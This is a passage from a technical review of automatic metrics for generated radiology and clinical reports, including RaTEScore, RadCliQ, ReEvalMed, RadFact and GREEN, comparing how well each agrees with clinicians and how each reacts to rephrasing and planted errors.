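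RaTEScore can make errors before it computes any embeddings. Its entity extractor had an F1 of only 0.571 on its test set, so it misses many entities and marks many wrongly. Step 3 also ignores entity types. If a report says "right pleural effusion, no left pleural effusion" and the extractor returns "pleural effusion" twice, the names are identical and the formula does not determine which one to pick. A wrong pick would penalise a correct report. RaTEScore also does not represent relations between entities, so a report that swaps the locations of two findings can keep a perfect score.

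On ReXVal, RaTEScore had a Kendall's tau of 0.527 with radiologists' error counts, against 0.515 for RadGraph F1 and 0.511 for BERTScore. These gaps are tiny for a sample of 200 candidates. RaTEScore's lead was slightly clearer on the full-length reports in RaTE-Eval (0.462, against 0.439 for RadGraph F1 and 0.413 for BERTScore). However, Zhao and colleagues built that benchmark, tuned RaTEScore on other reports from it, and used RaTEScore to help choose the candidates.

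Results from other groups are less favourable. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 generated chest X-ray reports against the images. RaTEScore's Spearman correlation with these judgements was 0.402, compared with 0.372 for RadGraph F1 and 0.467 for BERTScore. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the study does not show that RaTEScore's use of medical entities and embeddings is worse than plain BERTScore, but it gives no sign that it is better. The method has nevertheless spread to other specialties. *HARE* (2025) adapts it to histopathology reports, which describe tissue under the microscope.

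### Left and right, 3 cm and 8 cm

In the second row of the example, the candidate puts the opacity in the wrong lung but scores 0.99, higher than the correct rewording. The example's values are invented, and others could reverse that order, but naming the wrong side can never lower the score by more than the small gap between its cosine and 1. RaTEScore's penalty does not help, because "left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" both have the type Anatomy.

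Embeddings put "left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" close together because they measure how related two terms are, and the two lobes have almost the same definition, appear in the same kinds of sentences and get the same diseases. A clinician needs to know whether one term could replace the other without changing the patient's care. Synonyms are both closely related and interchangeable in this sense, but terms for the left and right sides of the body are only closely related.

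Measurements have the same problem. "3 cm" and "8 cm" differ by one character and occur in the same contexts, so training does little to help a model separate a 3-cm mass from an 8-cm one. None of RaTEScore's five entity types covers size, severity or change over time. These details affect the score only if the extraction program includes them in an entity's name, and then only through the cosine similarity.

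A stricter cutoff would not solve this. In the example, a metric that gave credit only above a cosine of 0.92 would reject "enlarged heart" and still accept the wrong lobe. A cutoff could separate the two cases only if synonyms were closer together than phrases naming opposite sides. SapBERT is trained toward this ordering for names with separate UMLS identifiers, but a dictionary of concepts cannot have an entry for every measurement.

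Rigid matching therefore makes a metric too sensitive to wording, and soft matching can make it too tolerant of a changed detail. Baharoon and colleagues tested both kinds of metric on RadJudge, a set of 30 small ranking problems that three chest radiologists had agreed on. RaTEScore, which uses soft matching, solved none of the three location problems and one of the three measurement problems. RadGraph F1, which uses rigid matching, did no better, though three problems per category is very few.

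### RadCliQ

Another approach is to combine metrics in the hope that each makes up for the others' mistakes. The best-known example is RadCliQ, from Yu and colleagues, who also released ReXVal. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists RadCliQ's four inputs as BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert vector similarity, which is the cosine between the CheXbert embeddings of two whole reports.

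A linear regression on the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal sets the weight of each input. RadCliQ is therefore a predicted number of errors, and a lower value is better. An early version used only two inputs, and its formula was

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

with each input rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average candidate gets 1.64 predicted errors, which is the average in ReXVal. A candidate one standard deviation above average on both inputs gets 0.56.

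Because RadCliQ is a weighted sum, it cannot fix a mistake that all its inputs share. If every input scores a report that names the wrong side of the body above a correct rewording, so does RadCliQ. BLEU and RadGraph F1 both tend to make this mistake, and the CheXbert labels do not record left or right. RadCliQ's output is also harder to interpret than its inputs, because a prediction of 2.1 errors does not show what the errors are.

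### The risk of testing on the fitting data

*ReFINE* (2024) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.631 between RadCliQ and the radiologists' error counts on the whole of ReXVal. That figure is partly circular because the full set includes the reports used to fit RadCliQ's weights. *FineRadScore* (2024) notes that the developers fitted RadCliQ on part of ReXVal and tested it on only 40 held-out pairs of reports. Those 40 pairs are a fairer test but give an imprecise estimate. Even with 50 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals that Baharoon and colleagues give for RadGraph F1 and BERTScore are mostly at least 0.3 wide.

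Overfitting is probably a small part of the problem, because a formula with four weights can't memorise 160 reports. The kind of report it was fitted to matters more. ReXVal's candidate reports were selected with the same four metrics that RadCliQ combines, so the regression was fitted to texts that were already among the best matches on one of them. The relation between scores and errors may be different in generated text. Some of RadCliQ's 0.631 may also reflect report length, which Schwartz and colleagues found to be correlated with ReXVal's pooled error counts.

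### Why later studies report lower figures

Later correlations with clinically significant errors are far lower, partly because generated reports are harder to score. On the 624 generated candidates in RadEvalExpert, *RadEval* reports a tau of only 0.107 for RadCliQ (with the sign flipped, so that higher is better). RadCliQ still came third of nine metrics. GREEN, the language-model judge, led with 0.183, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were indistinguishable from zero. When *RadEval* compared only candidates for the same study, RadCliQ dropped out of the top three. It correlated reliably with only one type of significant error, inarticulate writing, with a tau of 0.350. This makes sense for a score that includes BLEU and BERTScore, but detecting inarticulate writing isn't the purpose of a clinical metric.

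This reason cannot explain the results of Baharoon and colleagues, who went back to ReXVal and found a tau of 0.12 to 0.35 between RadCliQ and significant errors. They calculated it separately for the 50 candidates that each metric had selected:

| Candidates selected by | RadGraph F1 | BLEU | BERTScore | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
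| RadGraph F1 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

RadCliQ scores lowest in every row, below three of its own inputs. Smaller groups and a stricter definition of error would affect the inputs too. A weighted sum can do worse than its inputs, but it's odd for this to happen four times on the dataset the weights came from.

The calculation itself may be at fault. Baharoon and colleagues ran RadCliQ with the *RadEval* software, and *RadEval* describes composite scores like RadCliQ as challenging to replicate. The software's published RadCliQ scores are positive and higher for better systems, so it must convert the predicted error count in some way other than changing the sign. If it takes the reciprocal, predictions of 2, 0.5 and −0.1 errors become 0.5, 2 and −10, which gives the best report the worst score. A linear formula can predict a negative count for a near-copy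 of the reference, and ReXVal has many candidates close to the reference. This is a guess, but it would explain why the damage is greater on ReXVal than on generated reports.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues simply changed the sign, and in their study RadCliQ did better than all four of its inputs. Its Spearman correlation with the radiologists' judgements was 0.479, second only to GREEN's 0.700 among 14 metric variants. For normally distributed data, 0.479 would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.33, well below the 0.631 on ReXVal. They also averaged the scores of ten reports per X-ray before correlating them, which makes the task easier than scoring single reports.

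The reference reports limit any such correlation, because the radiologists in that study judged 30 of the 97 original reports clinically unacceptable.

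## What rephrasing and planted errors do to the scores

A weak correlation with clinicians' judgement shows that a metric fails, but not why. Researchers can isolate a cause by editing a report in a known way and scoring the edited copy against the original. These tests take less of clinicians' time than counting errors in generated reports, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers make the edits. All the tests described here use radiology reports.

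### ReEvalMed's 400 pairs

Li and colleagues built ReEvalMed from chest X-ray reports to measure discrimination and robustness across 12 aspects of a report, which they chose with clinicians. They consider four aspects especially important: location, severity, description (such as a lesion's shape and edges) and comparison with earlier scans. The other eight are negation, size and distance, uncertainty, terminology, internal contradiction, type of scan, noise (typing and grammar mistakes) and style.

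They took 50 reports at random from MIMIC-CXR and 20 detailed ones from ReXVal. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote them, changing one aspect at a time by leaving out a fact, inventing one or getting one wrong. Each of the four main aspects has ten significant and ten harmless pairs for each of these three types of change, which makes 240 pairs. Each of the other eight aspects has ten significant and ten harmless pairs, which makes 160. Clinicians reviewed all 400, and every pair comes with an explanation of why the change does or does not matter. Some of Li and colleagues' examples are:

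| Aspect | Significant change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "mildly enlarged" heart becomes "severely enlarged" | "severe" cardiomegaly becomes "moderate-to-severe" |
| Comparison | oedema "has improved" becomes "has worsened" | "no interval change" becomes "essentially unchanged" |
| Uncertainty | "indeterminate" for pneumonia becomes "pneumonia exists" | "possible infiltrate" becomes "infiltrate is likely present" |
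| Terminology | "pleural effusion" becomes "pleural empyema", an infection that needs urgent drainage | "endotracheal tube" becomes "breathing tube" |

Not every clinician would accept all of these labels. "Possible" and "likely" could lead to different decisions about antibiotics, for example.

Whether a change matters depends on more than the aspect it affects. In a report on lung cancer, placing the disease at the top of both lungs instead of only the right lung could make doctors abandon surgery. But Li and colleagues consider it harmless to omit "on the right" from a report of a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm), because the doctor can see the side on the image. A metric that only checked whether the sides agree would penalise both changes.

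For each metric, Li and colleagues separately averaged the scores of the 200 significant pairs and the 200 harmless pairs. The table shows these averages multiplied by 100. A good metric would have a low number in the first column and a high one in the second.

| Metric | Significant pairs | Harmless pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 | +2.7 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | +0.5 |
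| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | −4.3 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | −12.8 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 | −19.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | −21.9 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | −22.8 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | −36.6 |

Only CheXbert F1 and the language-model judge GREEN rank the two groups correctly, and the score differences between the groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Too few aspects and rigid matching

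Li and colleagues conclude that medical metrics that do not use a large language model often cover too few aspects or match too rigidly. They attribute CheXbert F1's failure to its 14 fixed labels, and RadGraph F1's to its sensitivity to exact phrasing and entity boundaries. RaTEScore matches more loosely, but in their view it does not account for clinical priority. They recommend building more clinical aspects into metrics.

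The scores for single aspects support the first part of this diagnosis. CheXbert's labels don't record location or severity, and CheXbert F1 averaged 99.9 when the rewritten report gave a significantly wrong location and 99.3 when it left out an important statement of severity. The labels do record negation and uncertainty, and CheXbert F1 did much better on these. It averaged 69.2 on significant negation errors and 83.8 on harmless ones. For uncertainty, it averaged 60.3 on significant errors and 89.7 on harmless ones.

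A metric that covers a clinical aspect can still score it poorly. RadGraph F1 includes location in its graphs, yet it averaged 90.5 when a location was significantly wrong and 61.3 when a location was harmlessly reworded. This is consistent with the criticism that its matching is too rigid, but the way Li and colleagues prepared the pairs could also explain it.

### The effect of the surrounding text

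In the significant pairs, Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report, so that the planted error was the main difference between the two texts. In the harmless pairs, they cut the surrounding text, sometimes down to the changed phrase, to keep metrics from giving a high score just because the rest of the report matched. Each decision is reasonable, but together they push any metric that measures overlap towards scoring the significant errors above the harmless changes.

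The following calculation applies RadGraph F1 to four changes to show how large the effect can be. It scores each change twice, once in the phrase alone and once inside a report whose other sentences contribute 20 entities and 10 relations, all copied exactly.

| Change | Clinical meaning | Phrase alone | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mild cardiomegaly" to "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" | Harmless | 0.17 | 0.87 |
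| "3-cm mass" to "3-cm lesion" | Harmless | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" to "large right pleural effusion" | Significant | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" to "small right pleural effusion" | Significant | 0.71 | 0.94 |

ReEvalMed's design tends to compare harmless changes from the "phrase alone" column (0.17 and 0.25) with significant changes from the "full report" column (0.88 and 0.94). When all four changes are in a full report, the scores range from 0.87 to 0.94, and the harmless and significant changes are mixed in the ranking. RadGraph F1 then correctly ranks "3-cm lesion" above the effusion with the wrong side and size, but still ranks the reworded heart finding last. Rigid matching is therefore a fault, but ReEvalMed exaggerates its effect.

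ReEvalMed's results show signs of the trimming. BLEU averaged 0 on the ten harmless pairs with an inaccurate severity, and 90.0 on the ten significant ones. BLEU-4 is normally zero when two texts share no run of four words, and a text as short as "severe cardiomegaly" has no such run. The differences in the results table also shrink roughly as matching becomes looser, from BLEU to RadGraph F1 to RaTEScore to BERTScore. Either explanation would account for this pattern, because trimming lowers scores most for metrics that give no credit to a changed word.

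Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall steadily as errors become more serious. They took four ReXVal reports and made five versions of each:

- group 0: changes of style only
- group 1: minor factual errors with no clinical consequence
- group 2: one significant error
- group 3: several significant errors, typically three
- group 4: a severe contradiction within the report

For every metric, the average score fell from group 0 to group 1, rose for group 2, fell for group 3 and rose again for group 4. Li and colleagues attribute the rises to smaller changes in the text, since the harmless errors in group 1 often changed more words than the single error in group 2, and a contradiction needs only one added sentence.

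This is weak evidence about any particular metric. Each average rests on only four pairs, and the agreement among metrics is not independent confirmation because they all scored the same 20 pairs. The criterion also conflicts with the main test. Li and colleagues count the fall from group 0 to group 1 as a success, although both groups are clinically insignificant and a robust metric should score them about the same.

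### Accuracy below 50%

An average can hide how often a metric is right about individual pairs. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ReEvalMed, therefore sets a cut-off for each metric and treats pairs that score below it as significant errors and pairs above it as harmless. Discrimination accuracy is the share of the 200 pairs with significant errors that this rule flags, and robustness accuracy is the share of the 200 harmless pairs that it passes.

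A very low cut-off would pass everything and a very high one would flag everything, so either could reach 100% on one measure and 0% on the other. Lu and colleagues tried every cut-off and kept the one that made the lower of the two accuracies as high as possible. These are the results for metrics that do not use a large language model:

| Metric | Discrimination accuracy | Robustness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
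| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| BERTScore with a radiology language model | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| RaTEScore | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| CheXbert F1 | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the average of the two columns extend four to five points either way, so CheXbert F1 is no better than chance (50%). Its average scores made it look slightly better because it scored a few types of significant error, such as changed certainty, much lower, while most pairs in both groups scored close to 1.

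The other five do clearly worse than chance. RadGraph F1's 28.5% means that its scores separate the two groups in the wrong direction, since a metric that merely lacked information would score both groups alike and end up near 50%. Flagging the pairs with high scores instead would make RadGraph F1 right 71.5% of the time and BLEU 81%. Reversed BLEU would even beat the 77.8% average of CRIMSON, the best of the eleven metrics compared, four of which use language models.

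The reversed rule, which treats wording close to the reference as a sign of a dangerous report, works only because the pairs with significant errors share more wording in ReEvalMed. The low accuracies therefore partly measure how Li and colleagues trimmed the text. The metrics are also partly at fault, because a metric that treated "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" as an acceptable version of "severe cardiomegaly" would give it a high score even if the text contained nothing else. Language models that judge the pairs directly catch more of the significant errors, though most of them also flag many harmless changes.

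### Two edits of the same report

A fairer test gives both kinds of edit the same surrounding text. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 599 triplets, each with a reference, a rewrite that keeps its meaning and a rewrite that reverses it. A metric passes a triplet if it scores the first rewrite above the second. The paper's own metric, which uses a language model, passed 597.

Zhao and colleagues had used a similar design to test RaTEScore, which gave the higher score to the rewrite with the same meaning 67% of the time. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, RaTEScore reached only 35.5%. Chance is 50% in both tests. The difference suggests that the surrounding text has a large influence, but the text may not explain the whole difference, since the edits also differ and Zhao and colleagues designed the metric they were testing.

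Yang and colleagues also made five increasingly corrupted versions of each of 2,448 real reports and checked whether the score fell at every step. RadSEM put all five versions in the right order for 81.9% of the reports, and the other metrics ordered them less consistently. This test also compares versions of the same report, but a more corrupted version probably differs from the original in more words, so even a metric with no medical knowledge could get part of the order right.

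The *AgentsEval* (2026) test set contains reports with three planted errors and three paraphrases that preserve the facts. BERTScore penalized the paraphrases less than word-matching metrics did, but it only weakly separated the correct reports from the wrong ones. This agrees with ReEvalMed, where it averaged above 90 on both groups.

Matching the context does not help if researchers misjudge what their edits mean. *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compares how much BLEU and BERTScore react to harmless and harmful edits in reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. It counts replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion" as harmless, but in the standard terminology a protrusion is a type of herniation and a bulge is not, so this edit can change the diagnosis. It counts exchanging "stenosis" and "narrowing" as harmful, although the two words mean the same thing in most reports.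 The comparison would therefore penalize a metric for treating either edit correctly.

A test on coronary CT, which images the heart's arteries, avoids this problem with a simpler substitution. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, replaced half of the words for severity with matching percentages, so that "severe stenosis" could become "80% stenosis". Most of the 13 existing metrics then gave lower scores. CIDEr, which compares runs of words and gives more weight to rare ones, fell by 0.50. A dictionary of synonyms would not prevent such losses, because "severe" and "80%" are not synonyms, and the metric needs a rule for which percentages count as severe.

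Ye and colleagues then removed a growing share of the clinical information from each report, from none to all of it. Ideally the score would fall in proportion from 1 to 0, a slope of 1. BERTScore's slope was only 0.32, so it only weakly distinguished complete reports from reports without any findings. GREEN's scores scattered widely around its trend line. The paper's own metric did almost perfectly on both tests, as expected, since it extracts the same severity terms and findings that the tests altered.

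### Chest CT

In CTest-Metric, Sharma and colleagues tested metrics on longer reports, using chest CT reports generated by seven systems that were all trained on the CT-RATE collection. For the rephrasing part of the test, a language model reworded each generated report without changing its clinical content. Sharma and colleagues then scored both versions against the original reference and compared the scores.

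Rewording the reports lowered BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. RadGraph F1 was the least stable of the medical metrics, with changes from −42% to +69%. GREEN and CRG changed least. This is expected for CRG, because rewording seldom changes which diagnoses a report mentions.

Rewording can raise a score by 69% because a generated report already differs from its reference, and the new wording may happen to be closer to the radiologist's vocabulary rather than further from it. Percentages also make small changes in low scores look large. For instance, a rise in RadGraph F1 from 0.10 to 0.17 would be a 70% increase. Still, a developer who compared two generators with RadGraph F1 could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy.

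For the second part, the same language model planted one, two or many errors in the reference reports. Each metric gives an untouched reference a perfect or nearly perfect score, and the table shows how much the errors lowered it.

| Metric | One error | Two errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | −0.089 | −0.165 | −0.397 |
| GREEN | −0.081 | −0.128 | −0.605 |

BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even when the report contained many errors. RadGraph F1 was among the metrics most sensitive to both planted errors and rewording.

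These results look more favourable to RadGraph F1 than ReEvalMed's, but the metric behaves similarly in both. A CT report with one planted error still scores about 0.91, or 91 on ReEvalMed's scale, which is higher than the 81.4 that Li and colleagues regard as a failure to penalise significant errors. Sharma and colleagues compared the drop in score with the drops in other metrics, while Li and colleagues compared the score itself with the scores of harmless pairs.

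Sharma and colleagues' two measurements cannot show whether RadGraph F1 changes more with errors than with style. The rewording results are percentage changes in the scores of generated reports, while the error results are absolute drops from a perfect match. A direct comparison would require rewording the references too. Sharma and colleagues also note that nobody independently checked the edits, and that the planted errors were mostly wrong sides and reversed negations. The test therefore gives little information about errors in severity, size or change over time.

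The last part of CTest-Metric compares the metrics with expert ratings on the 175 reports where the metrics disagreed most, 25 from each generator. GREEN had the highest Spearman correlation with those ratings, 0.70, ahead of RadGraph F1 at 0.53. The correlations for the four general-purpose text metrics were between 0.26 and 0.35, and CRG's was negative.

Because of this selection, the correlations do not show how the metrics perform on ordinary reports. The selection may also favour a metric whose scores vary widely, because extreme scores create the disagreement that gets a report selected. There were only two reviewers, and they sought a second opinion only on ambiguous cases, so most ratings probably reflect one person's judgement.

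### Radiologists' verdicts on generated reports

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes report generators actually make. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested metrics on real mistakes in generated chest X-ray reports. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma wrote ten reports for each X-ray study from the images and the reason for the scan.

Two board-certified radiologists judged the reports with CLARITY, a rubric with 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, heart outline, bones and foreign material. In each category they marked whether the finding was relevant to the patient and whether the report got it right, got it wrong or left it out. A report is admissible if it gets all the relevant findings right, even if it has errors in irrelevant categories. This rule separates significant from harmless errors for each patient, whereas the designers of a planted-error test have to decide in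 advance which edits matter.

The radiologists had time to finish 97 of the 293 available studies, each with ten generated reports, and found 39.4% of the 970 reports admissible. For each study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged each metric's scores over the ten reports and correlated the result with the share of admissible reports.

| Metric | Spearman's rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
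| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ, version 1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadCliQ, version 0 | 0.476 | 0.288 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| FORTE, pooled | 0.432 | 0.247 to 0.586 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert vector similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| FORTE, degree | 0.383 | 0.208 to 0.536 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
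| FORTE, impression | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.445 |
| FORTE, feature | 0.229 | 0.026 to 0.399 |
| FORTE, landmark | 0.135 | −0.068 to 0.310 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore all matched Lu and colleagues' verdicts less often than chance would. On generated reports, however, higher scores go with better reports, which is further evidence that the reversal in ReEvalMed comes mainly from the trimmed pairs.

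The study gives less support to the idea that rigid matching is the main problem. If it were, RaTEScore should clearly outperform RadGraph F1, but their intervals overlap almost completely. However, averaging over ten reports may hide some of the difference, because chance differences in wording partly cancel out.

After averaging, the correlation compares patients instead of reports on the same X-ray, so a metric can do well by giving easy patients higher scores. ReEvalMed and CTest-Metric hold the patient constant and test only the effect of the edit. The CLARITY study therefore cannot show that RadGraph F1 or BERTScore would pass those tests if the context were balanced.

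CheXbert F1 comes last, and its result is the most consistent across the studies. It performed at chance in Lu and colleagues' analysis and shows no positive relation with the radiologists here. Kontogeorgis and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the reference and the equal weight it gives to every error.

The formula may add a third problem. The study calculated F1 on positive labels only, so a candidate with a positive label scores 0 if the reference has none, however trivial the finding. The radiologists could still accept such a report. A metric with few labels therefore misses most details, and its score changes too much in response to the few differences it can detect.

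FORTE's separate category scores give a first indication of which aspects matter. The degree category (size and intensity) had the highest correlation of the four, and the landmark category (anatomy) had the lowest. This does not establish that severity matters more than location, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues used the official FORTE categories, whose published keywords were written for brain CT, so the anatomy vocabulary may fit chest X-rays badly. Kontogeorgis and colleagues also added a pooled score that combines all four categories, and it did better than any of them alone.

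FORTE's agreement with radiologists on coronary CT also depends on whether they score reports or choose between them. Ye and colleagues replaced its keywords with coronary terms and found that its scores on 30 generated reports correlated with radiologists' scores at a Pearson's r of 0.70. But when radiologists chose the better of two generated reports, FORTE agreed with them in only 51.3% of 160 pairs. Some of the disagreements may be ties, which are likely when a metric counts a short list of keywords.

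The choice of metric had practical consequences in the CLARITY study, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues also used CheXbert F1 for conformal prediction, a statistical method designed to return a set of candidate reports that includes at least one acceptable report at a chosen rate. They counted a report as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4 and aimed for a rate of 70%, then checked the sets against the radiologists' verdicts. One version returned about five reports per patient and included an admissible one 67% to 68% of the time. The other reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning nearly all ten reports. With a stricter cut-off of 0.6, neither version could produce a usable set at the 70% target.

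## Language models that check claims and count errors

GREEN agreed with clinicians more closely than any other metric in both the CLARITY study and CTest-Metric. The metrics it beat use a formula to compare units taken from the two texts, such as words, concept identifiers, diagnosis labels, entity graphs or embeddings. In GREEN, a language model is used to check whether one text supports a statement in the other. It can accept "mild cardiomegaly" when the other text has "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", without a dictionary entry that links the phrases. It can also reject "left lower lobe opacity" when the other text places the opacity on the right, even if the texts' embeddings are close.

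Researchers call this relation entailment. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. For example, "small left pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion", but not the reverse. Checking entailment does not require the texts to share terms, but the score depends on the judge's medical knowledge and on how strictly its instructions define support.

### DocLens

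For consultation notes, the main example is DocLens. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DocLens*, also applied it to summaries of radiology reports and of patients' questions. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 splits the reference into claims that each state one fact.
2. The judge marks each claim 1 if the candidate fully supports it and 0 if not. The average is the claim recall.
3. The same procedure in the other direction, with claims from the candidate checked against the reference, gives the claim precision.
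4. For attribution, the candidate has to cite the lines of the conversation behind each sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited lines fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

Suppose again that the reference is "burning chest pain, denies shortness of breath" and the candidate is "burning chest pain, has shortness of breath". MEDCON gives this pair 1.00. Each text contains two claims, and they agree only on the chest pain, so claim recall and claim precision are both 0.50.

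Attribution needs no reference text, so it can accept a detail that the conversation supports but the reference omits. Claim precision counts such a detail as an error. In one of the paper's examples, the experts preferred a note that included a normal heart tracing (EKG), although the reference did not mention it.

### "Lungs are clear"

Another example from Xie and colleagues compares two generated versions of a physical examination. The reference contains five claims:

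| Claim in the reference | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent distress | Supported | Missing |
| No carotid bruits (abnormal sounds in the neck arteries) | Supported | Missing |
| Lungs clear, with no wheezes, rales or rhonchi | Supported | Supported |
| Grade 2/6 heart murmur | Supported | Supported |
| Mild swelling (1+ oedema) in both legs | Supported | Supported |
| **Claim recall** | 1.00 | 0.60 |
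| **ROUGE-L recall** | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **MEDCON recall** | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The experts preferred note A, which also scored higher on claim recall, while note B scored higher on ROUGE-L and MEDCON. Neither note mentions the abnormal breath sounds wheezes, rales or rhonchi. Both say only that the lungs are clear on listening, which a doctor knows rules out all three sounds, but a term matcher counts them as three missing concepts.

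A judge without this knowledge makes the same mistake as the term matcher. In a similar example, the open model Mistral did not accept "clear bilaterally" as support for the claim about breath sounds. It also made the opposite mistake, accepting a murmur as fully described although the note left out that the murmur was unchanged, and taking "no tenderness" in the abdomen as evidence that there were no masses.

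### The expert study

Xie and colleagues compared claim recall with other metrics on generated ACI-BENCH notes, in the sections on the physical examination and on the assessment and plan. Three experts judged each pair of notes without knowing which models had written them. They marked what share of the reference's claims each note supported and chose the note they found more complete. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and the experts' completeness scores. Each row covers a different set of notes, so the results for GPT-4 vary.

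| Compared with claim recall by GPT-4 | Examination: this metric | Examination: GPT-4 | Plan: this metric | Plan: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.27 | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| MEDCON recall | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Claim recall by TRUE, a smaller entailment model | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Claim recall by Mistral | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

These gaps overstate the difference on ordinary notes. To save the experts' time, Xie and colleagues showed them only pairs where the two metrics ranked different notes higher, so whenever one metric matched an expert's preference, the other did not. Claim recall and MEDCON disagreed on only 10% of the 2,460 pairs for the examination and 20% for the plan, so on most pairs a developer would choose the same note with either metric.

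The experts also worked from the list of claims that GPT-4 had extracted, and their task nearly matched the definition of claim recall. The correlations therefore show that GPT-4 checks claims much as people do, but they are weaker evidence that the list contains the right claims. The experts' free choices of the more complete note are better evidence, and these also agreed more often with claim recall than with ROUGE-L or MEDCON. But the experts were five researchers in biomedical machine learning, not practising clinicians, and they assessed only completeness, so the study did not test claim precision or attribution against human judgement.

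GPT-4 is also much less reliable on difficult claims. Xie and colleagues took 100 claims on which at least two judges had disagreed and had one person settle each one. GPT-4 agreed with that person on 66% of them when it had to explain its answer first and return it in a fixed format, and on 48% without these instructions. On a set of 20 claims, it matched the majority of three annotators 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a fourth annotator.

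### RadFact

RadFact checks entailment between radiology reports in both directions. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a generator for chest X-ray reports. A language model first splits each report into sentences with one finding each. The open 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 then checks each sentence against the whole other report and lists the sentences that support it.

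- Logical precision is the share of the candidate's sentences that the reference entails.
- Logical recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the candidate entails.

The judge can match one sentence to several. "Bilateral pleural effusions" in the reference supports both "left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" in the candidate, but the candidate needs both of those sentences to support "bilateral pleural effusions" in the reference. An entity graph would treat "bilateral", "left" and "right" as three different words.

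The two scores also separate a missing detail from a wrong one:

| Reference | Candidate | Logical precision | Logical recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | Left pleural effusion | 1 | 0 |
| Small left pleural effusion | Small right pleural effusion | 0 | 0 |
| Small left and large right effusion | Large left and small right effusion | 0 | 0 |

These scores assume that the judge reads every pair correctly. RadGraph F1 was 0.71 for the second pair and 1.00 for the third. RadFact is stricter because a single wrong detail makes the whole sentence unsupported. But it does not weight errors by clinical significance, so a slightly wrong size lowers the score as much as an invented tumour.

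On ReXVal, the F1 of RadFact's two scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.59 with the radiologists' total error counts and 0.62 with their counts of significant errors. Bannur and colleagues point out that RadFact checks every kind of sentence, including those outside ReXVal's error categories, which lowers the agreement.

The splitting step can also hide errors, because its instructions exclude speculation and interpretation, such as "highly suggestive of pneumonia". Bannur and colleagues found that this removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia in a set of MIMIC-CXR reports, because radiologists usually mention pneumonia as a possible explanation for what they see. Cardiomegaly kept 96% of its mentions. If a candidate suggested pneumonia and the reference did not, or the reverse, the difference would usually be removed before it reached the judge.

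### GREEN

GREEN asks the judge to compare whole reports and list the errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 do this for 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on GPT-4's answers, so that a hospital can run the metric without sending patient data to an outside company. For each pair, the judge writes an explanation, lists the clinically significant and insignificant errors in ReXVal's six categories, and lists the findings that match. With M matched findings and E significant errors,

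GREEN = M / (M + E)

and the score is 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors cost nothing.

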